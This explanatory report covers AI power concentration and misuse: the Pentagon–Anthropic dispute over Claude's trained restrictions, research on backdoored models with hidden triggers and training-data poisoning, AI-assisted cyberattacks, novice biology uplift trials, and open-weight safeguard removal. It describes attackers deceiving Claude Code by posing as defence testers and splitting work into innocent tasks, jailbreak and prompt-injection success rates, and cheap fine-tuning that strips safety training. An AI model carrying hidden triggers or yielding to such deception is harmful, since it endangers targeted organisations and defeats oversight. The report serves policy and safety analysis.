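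On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

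The government's best argument is that voters elect the president, who is answerable for the armed forces, but do not elect Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail it during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive mission abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and adds that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned that the company might add new red lines later (Axios, *Government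 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch to disable Claude, and that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. The designation went much further than ending purchases. It labeled the company a threat to national security and kept contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The courts have split. On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and set it aside. It noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and that officials kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. The judge held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not use national security as a pretext for punishing a critic.

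On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions were irrelevant. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. According to the San Francisco ruling, one of the refusals occurred when a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

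Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception and that an openly stated contract term is neither. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being called a security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

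In this dispute, the government tried to coerce an AI company, and the courts have partly blocked it. Neither ruling found that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel supply. But a government can control an AI system by controlling its maker, as this one showed again in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the public, but it also makes it easier for a government to find one that will accept its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

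### Looking for hidden loyalties

Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, but it applies to every supplier, since a company that accepts every contract term could still have trained its model to serve someone else. The Pentagon conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully understand.

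Removing hidden behaviour from a model is difficult. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers gave standard safety training to models with hidden triggers, including one that wrote flawed code when triggered. The behaviour often survived, especially in the larger models. When the researchers trained a model on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. In 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 altered documents in the training data could plant a trigger in models of quite different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than a secret loyalty.

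Detection has also improved. Follow-up work found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could reveal when one of the 2024 models was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew roughly what to look for. An auditor of a commercial model does not know whether there is anything to find, and usually has much less access to the model. Nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a model that a government or company relies on. So far there is evidence only of techniques for creating one, mostly in simplified laboratory versions.

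### What these cases leave open

No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is. None of these governments and companies had a large lead in AI over everyone else. Beraja and colleagues found 7,837 Chinese firms in the facial-recognition business, and Grok had strong competitors. The Chinese police had an advantage over protesters because they had cameras, records and the power to arrest people, which protesters would still lack even with the same software.

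Surveillance is also much older than AI. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. A government can watch its citizens without AI if it employs enough people, so not all of the repression in Iran or China can be counted as harm from AI. The *AI-tocracy* estimate is unusual in isolating AI's effect, but it covers one country and one technology, and its data end before ChatGPT appeared. Public evidence probably also misses blackmail and other threats that succeed without being exposed.

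## How could broad access spread the same harms?

Courts, journalists and customers can watch a handful of governments and companies, as they did with xAI and the Pentagon, but not everyone who uses a popular AI model. With enough users, broad access can be dangerous even if almost all of them are harmless.

Suppose that N people can use a model capable of helping to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p of trying and succeeding in any one year. A given person does nothing of the kind with probability 1 − p. The chance that all N do nothing is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so

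*chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N.*

If each user has a one in ten million chance of causing such harm in a given year, 100 users create a yearly risk of about 0.001%. A million users create a risk of about 9.5% a year, or 63% over ten years.

The formula treats users as independent, equally capable and unopposed. Real attackers copy one another, so a first attack could raise p for everyone else. If they act in groups or waves, there will be more years without an attack, but the bad years will be worse. Differences in ability matter less, because p can be an average across users, though that average depends on who has access. A hundred scientists vetted by a company have more skill and less reason to attack than a hundred members of the public. Defence would lower p, perhaps by a lot if the defenders have AI too.

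One in ten million is a convenient figure that nobody has measured, and it is far too high for today's chatbots. At that rate, ChatGPT's nearly a billion weekly users would cause about 100 catastrophes a year, and there have been none. If p, the yearly risk per user, were above three in a billion, there would be less than a 5% chance of a year without a catastrophe among a billion users. But p depends on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so this record is weak evidence about stronger models or ones without safeguards.

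More people can gain access to advanced AI even if no company decides to widen it. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls to about 0.1% of its starting value within five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in 2031, and rules that apply only to the largest training runs would not cover it. Kembery warns that this progress could stall, but people who download an open-weight model do not have to train one.

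### How long would a civilisation last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended the same reasoning over centuries. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to know whether biotechnology could explain why humans have found no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or governments able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them does so. The first attack ends everything. The chance of surviving y years is therefore (1 − P)^(E × y), and setting this to one half gives

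*median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.*

If a million people could end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, the median time until one did would be seven years. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, it would be 700 years. To gauge how many people might gain this ability, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If all 180,000 could end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of doing so, the median would be 39 years.

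The risk can become significant long before the median time to an attack. If each of 10,000 possible attackers has a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, the median is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1% after ten years. Sotos thought planners should compare that shorter period with the time needed to develop a defence.

Sotos acknowledged that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetics, so his count shows how many could learn to use a dangerous technique if someone found one. He also assumed that every attack succeeds and that defenders never catch up. On the second point, he argued that each new kind of attack may need its own defence, so one period of vulnerability could follow another without a gap.

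How long humanity survives depends heavily on whether a single attack is enough to end it. Sotos built on a 2013 model by Cooper, in which each attack killed about half the population and humanity lasted 8,000 years on average. That average is less reassuring than it sounds, because Cooper assumed ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of launching an attack each year, which means about a thousand attacks a year at the start.

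### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case of this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The police could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 people in today's population.

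An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom calls this luck, since nobody could have known it before doing the physics. His hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless present conditions change in certain ways. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The present conditions are that states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out forbidden acts, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it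 is false.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few individuals or small groups among the many who could | Hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity | Easy nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors, mainly states | They gain by acting, or fear that a rival will act first | A nuclear first strike that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate |
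| 2b | A great many people, each doing a little damage | Ordinary self-interest | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | Anyone who uses the technology | They do not know the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Broad access to AI mainly raises the danger of types 1 and 2b. Restricting AI to a few governments would not reduce the danger of type 2a, because those governments are the ones that would strike.

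A technology can create a type 1 vulnerability without being easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. He also doubts that reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives would help much. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows whether a new weapon would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If one were enough, cutting the number from 8,000 to 4,000 would still leave far too many.

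His general remedy is policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing such an attack, and a world authority able to make every state take part. In one scenario, everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can call in the police or a drone. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would have to be in place before anyone discovered the dangerous technology, because the first attack might come only days later.

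This remedy requires extremely narrow control. The people running the system would have a record of every conversation and machines to analyse it in place of human staff who might refuse, which is what an aspiring dictator needs. Bostrom writes that a single superpower strong enough to impose the scheme on everyone else would satisfy his hypothesis. He accepts that despots could use such surveillance against rebels and that the capture of a world government might permanently end political progress. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also describes more modest steps against biological attack, such as background checks for laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine.

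### Replies to Bostrom

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have brought humanity closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's people. A world government would want to keep its nuclear weapons and AI to itself, and would suppress any invention that threatened its position, including some that might protect people. The essay argues for faster and wider technological progress instead, so that protective inventions such as cheap vaccines arrive sooner. The historical point is strong, but the alternative is weaker because faster progress also brings dangerous inventions forward. Even a quickly designed vaccine takes time to test and manufacture, while people can copy the instructions for a weapon in seconds.

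Other critics ask who would decide what counts as a threat. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that measures taken in the name of humanity could serve a global security elite and strengthen existing hierarchies. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so extreme surveillance could increase their number and raise p in the formula. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The effect is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of its size.

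The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. His reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), points out that nobody had produced a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they once could. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend of this kind and found none. This is the best evidence that the danger has been small so far. It is less informative about a technology that suddenly removes an old obstacle, because the trend would stay flat for a long time and then jump.

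In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose long safe history is misleading. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The burning sand would release more oxygen from the air and set the planet alight. Nielsen also describes the opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are unlikely to discover any such recipe for destruction. Neither he nor Bostrom claims to know which kind of world we live in.

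### Skill and motive

Even if AI never discovers an easier weapon, it could make the real world more like Bostrom's by helping unskilled people use the difficult ones. Amodei makes this point when he argues that the same person rarely has both the ability and the wish to kill on a huge scale.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one in a million wants to kill as many others as possible and one in 10,000 has the skill to make a contagious weapon. That means 100 people have the motive. If skill and motive are unrelated, there is only about a 1% chance that any of those 100 also has the skill. If AI gives everybody the skill, all 100 have both. Amodei thinks people with one tend to lack the other, in which case the danger is lower today and AI would increase it even more.

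There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, was a biodefence researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei believes this was because they could not make or obtain one.

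Amodei worries less that a model will reveal dangerous facts than that it will patiently help a novice fix mistakes. A novice who got stuck could ask the model what had gone wrong, as if calling computer support, and keep doing so for weeks or months. He wrote in January 2026 that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. If they tripled p, each user's yearly chance of causing the harm, from one in ten million, the yearly risk from a million users would rise from 9.5% to 26%. Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company, Anthropic, sells hosted models with safeguards and competes with developers who give theirs away. But other researchers can run similar tests.

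### What stands in an attacker's way

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. A disease may infect the person who releases it and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, few of whom would work patiently for months. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, do prepare for a long time, and that one attack would be enough. Even so, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. The objection is a good reason to expect a very low p, but p has to be lower the more users there are. To keep the yearly risk below 0.1%, it must be under one in a billion with a million users, and under one in a trillion with a billion users.

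Materials can be a stronger barrier than knowledge, and a chatbot cannot supply them. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought anyone who had the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. Yet according to Bostrom, no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, although both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda wanted one. Biological materials are easier to get than plutonium. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer would still need to turn the sequence into a working virus, which takes laboratory practice as well as instructions. AI therefore adds most to the danger where lack of know-how is the main obstacle for attackers.

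Most large-scale harm has also required an organisation. Sotos counts someone as able to end civilisation only if they can both make a weapon and deliver it. He put the number who could do so with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are fairly well known. A contagious disease needs much less delivery because its victims spread it, and software can copy itself. AI agents could also take over the planning and purchasing that once needed accomplices. Any accomplice might go to the police, so replacing them with AI would help a terrorist just as it would help someone plotting an AI-enabled coup. An attack that still needs many people, such as placing bombs in hundreds of cities, would be much harder to hide.

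### Mistakes by the well-meaning

A person can also cause a catastrophe while trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one person mistakenly judges it beneficial, whatever the others conclude.

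In the paper's example, the true value of the step is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. If p is the chance of this honest mistake, the chance that at least one of N people makes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50% for four people and 97% for 20. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported them for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

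Companies with equally dangerous models are in a similar position when each decides whether to publish the weights. If just one is optimistic enough to publish, everyone gets access to such a model. Bostrom and colleagues recommend being more cautious when more people could act. In one version of the problem, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 1, whereas someone deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero. Alternatively, the group can vote. A company might also treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that publishing is unwise, though this is weak evidence if they are holding back to protect their profits.

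The paper concedes that history does not clearly support its advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Independent action also protects against narrow control, because the more employees know about a plan to seize power, the more likely one of them is to expose it. Whether independent action is a danger or a safeguard therefore depends largely on whether others can undo it. Nobody can recall a released virus or published model weights the way a newspaper can correct a false accusation.

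### Power over people nearby

Most people who want power over others want it over someone they know. Domination can exist in a home, a workplace or a village as well as in a state. On this small scale, it is often limited by a shortage of time and helpers. A controlling husband cannot read all of his wife's messages, but an AI system with access to her phone could summarise them every evening and warn him if she was planning to leave. An employer could use software to listen to every call and identify staff who were discussing a union. A local strongman could replace a network of informers with cheap cameras and face recognition, and a gang could use AI to threaten thousands of shopkeepers without recruiting people who might talk to the police.

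These harms don't require the rare motives of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. If one user in a thousand would use AI to control another person, a million users would produce about 1,000 victims. The expected number of victims matters more here than the chance of at least one, which is practically 100%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. The argument rests on how people who control others already do so, which shows how AI could help them but not how often it does.

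Giving the victims the same AI would help some of them find hidden tracking software, record abuse or learn their legal rights. But the husband may know his wife's passcode and pay her phone bill, the employer owns the computers and can dismiss people, and the gang has guns. As with the Chinese police, equal software would not remove these advantages. People under local domination can sometimes go to the police or move away, which is much harder when the state itself is the oppressor. They have less protection where the police work for the strongman. Bostrom briefly considers an invention that makes organised crime much easier to expand, and suggests that states might then need unprecedented surveillance powers to control it. In that case, small-scale domination would also be an argument for narrow control.

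A provider of hosted AI would find this kind of misuse particularly hard to stop because a request to summarise a family's messages or rank a company's employees looks like ordinary work, while a request for help with a dangerous virus is unusual enough to attract attention.

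## What harm has widely available AI done so far?

Criminals were breaking into computers and terrorists were trying to grow pathogens long before chatbots existed, so an attack in which someone used AI might have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of hosted models and older technology.

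*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing how much harm a model adds. An analyst defines the threat exactly, works out how large it would be without the model, and examines how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, judges how hard it would be to defend against the extra danger, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a model can write thousands of fluent scam emails, but each still has to get past a spam filter and the security software on the victim's computer. If those defences stop nearly all of the emails, the more fluent writing adds little harm.

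How much harm AI seems to have done depends on what it is compared with. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it compared Fable 5 with other public models. By that measure almost any new model looks fairly harmless, because a slightly weaker one is already available. But if ten models come out in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, together they multiply that chance by about 2.6. Measuring the effect of AI as a whole therefore requires comparing the present with a world without it. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found the research on cyberattacks and biological weapons too thin to measure the marginal risk of open models. The evidence has since grown, most of all on cyberattacks.

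### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model operate hacking tools, check the results and try again. Security teams use these programs to test their own defences. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models, or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The effects on victims have ranged from outages to intrusions into their systems.

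In AI-driven attacks, the UK's cyber agency has seen attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, and it thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI frameworks used are faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

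Low cost can cause harm without any new technique. An attack pays when

*chance of success × gain > cost of trying.*

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of making $20,000 from a small company with weak security, so that an attempt is worth $200 on average. An attacker whose time costs $1,000 would leave the company alone, but one who can send an AI agent for $10 would attack it and every company like it. The figures are invented, but they show why the marginal risk falls heavily on organisations whose main protection was that they weren't worth an attacker's time. The NCSC's advice is sound, but many of these organisations have not followed it. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes firms that cannot keep up with the incidents and blame AI, though others in the industry disagree.

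### Confirmed and suspected cases

The most striking figures come from Japan. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 166 reports of personal data leaking through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026). The figures do not show whether AI was involved. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches are commonly believed to be due to AI tools, but it does not trace particular cases to them.

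The 830 reports may also reflect fewer than 830 attacks, because a company and the contractor that holds its data may both report the same leak, and one attack on a shared service can affect many customers. On 13 November, a single attack on the online service KARTE caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). But the regulator's count leaves out firms in industries such as finance and telecommunications that report through other ministries.

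Investigators have confirmed the use of AI in far fewer cases. In October the Japanese security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae said it had found a framework called ARTEX on computers that attackers had used against Japanese companies. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports about 20 targets linked to one system and six more sets of attack computers that used AI. Eight companies had disclosed breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026).

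The European Commission has also confirmed an attack, which it detected on 22 October. Its spokesman called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", and the attackers reportedly used ARTEX. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attack was expensive and inconvenient for a large institution, but far from catastrophic.

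On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including governments and police forces. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws on the bureau's own investigations and on reports from victims. Its title uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI because a presidential order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI names no victims or culprits and gives no total, so outsiders cannot tell even roughly how many attacks there were.

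ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a free tool. It came out in July 2026 as open-source software for testing defences, and attackers were misusing it by August. GitHub, which hosted it, no longer offered it after 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About nine-tenths of them (7,596) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams rather than attackers.

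### A spying campaign on a hosted model

Providers of hosted models can watch for attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The attackers told the model that it was testing defences for a security firm, and they split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got into a few of their targets.

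The attackers had to check the model's output because it sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

If the group had run an open-weight model on rented machines, only the victims could have noticed the intrusion. Even with a hosted model, the provider detected the campaign only after some break-ins had succeeded. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which gave few technical details that outsiders could check and has a commercial interest in showing that hosted models are safer. Nobody can tell from one detected campaign how many others a provider missed. The illegal resellers that the NCSC warned about make detection harder, because a provider can see the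 reseller's account but not the customer behind it.

### Can AI teach a novice laboratory work?

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, so a good answer may not help a beginner much. The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 with a trial that randomly assigned who got AI help.

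*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers registered their plan before it began. An association of leading AI companies helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

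AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three-quarters of the time.

The intermediate results look better for AI. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people produced all 17 results on related tasks, so the measures are far from independent.

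So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough calculation from the nine who did puts the true ratio between about a fifth and nearly three. The trial therefore doesn't rule out Amodei's statement that models of that period might double or triple the chance of success in several areas, but it provides little evidence for it. A more secure conclusion is that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

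AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so beginners who learn to use them better could gain more than these did.

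The two results are compatible because a model can supply a plan and explain a mistake, but a beginner still has to do the work by hand. This supports the view that practical skill remains an obstacle for attackers, though it also shows that AI has lowered the earlier obstacles.

It is harder to say what either study implies about real attackers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and a legal reason to be there, which a terrorist would lack. But a terrorist could spend longer than eight weeks and would probably care more about the outcome. The trials also tested novices. Someone like Bruce Ivins, who already knew how to handle pathogens, might gain either more or less from AI than a beginner, and GovAI expects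 trials with experts to be much harder to run.

All three companies had also released stronger models by the time Active Site's results came out in February 2026, and Anthropic has since added Mythos Preview and Fable 5. GovAI therefore recommends a new trial every six months. Such trials could change forecasts substantially. People surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future result showing a fivefold benefit with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

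### Safeguards on open-weight models

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often got past the safeguards of models that their developers could still improve. The developer of an open-weight model cannot improve the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

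Many attackers do not need to go to that trouble. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. When the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read, agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them. Weak safeguards therefore endanger the model's own users as well as their potential victims. The US government regards China as a rival, so its tests may be biased, but attackers' behaviour also suggests that the safeguards are weak. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that safeguards on older open models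 "are easy to overcome" and that an attacker who meets a refusal can simply start again.

Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, its developer has to ask how dangerous the model would be without them. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI deliberately trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI sold as a hosted service, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Measuring marginal risk in this way is sensible for a single release. Its weakness is that the baseline moves, since the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss.

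Developers could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models on text after removing material about biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use the missing facts if someone included them in the prompt. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can write and repair software needs much of the knowledge an attacker would want.

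Kimi K3's lack of skill may be better protection than its safeguards. In the British test mentioned earlier, it was far behind the frontier at cyberattack, and a user can remove a refusal far more easily than add an ability. This protection is temporary if open-weight models keep improving. Johnson explains that a good software framework makes an old model much more dangerous than it would be alone, because it can manage the model's memory, guide its actions and call in a person when necessary. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked for a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw.

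### Who the attackers were

Where attackers have been identified, they have been states or criminals. The FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, and CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. An operation of that size would once have needed a team. In many recent cases, however, nobody has identified the attacker, so the share of attacks carried out by each kind of attacker is unknown.

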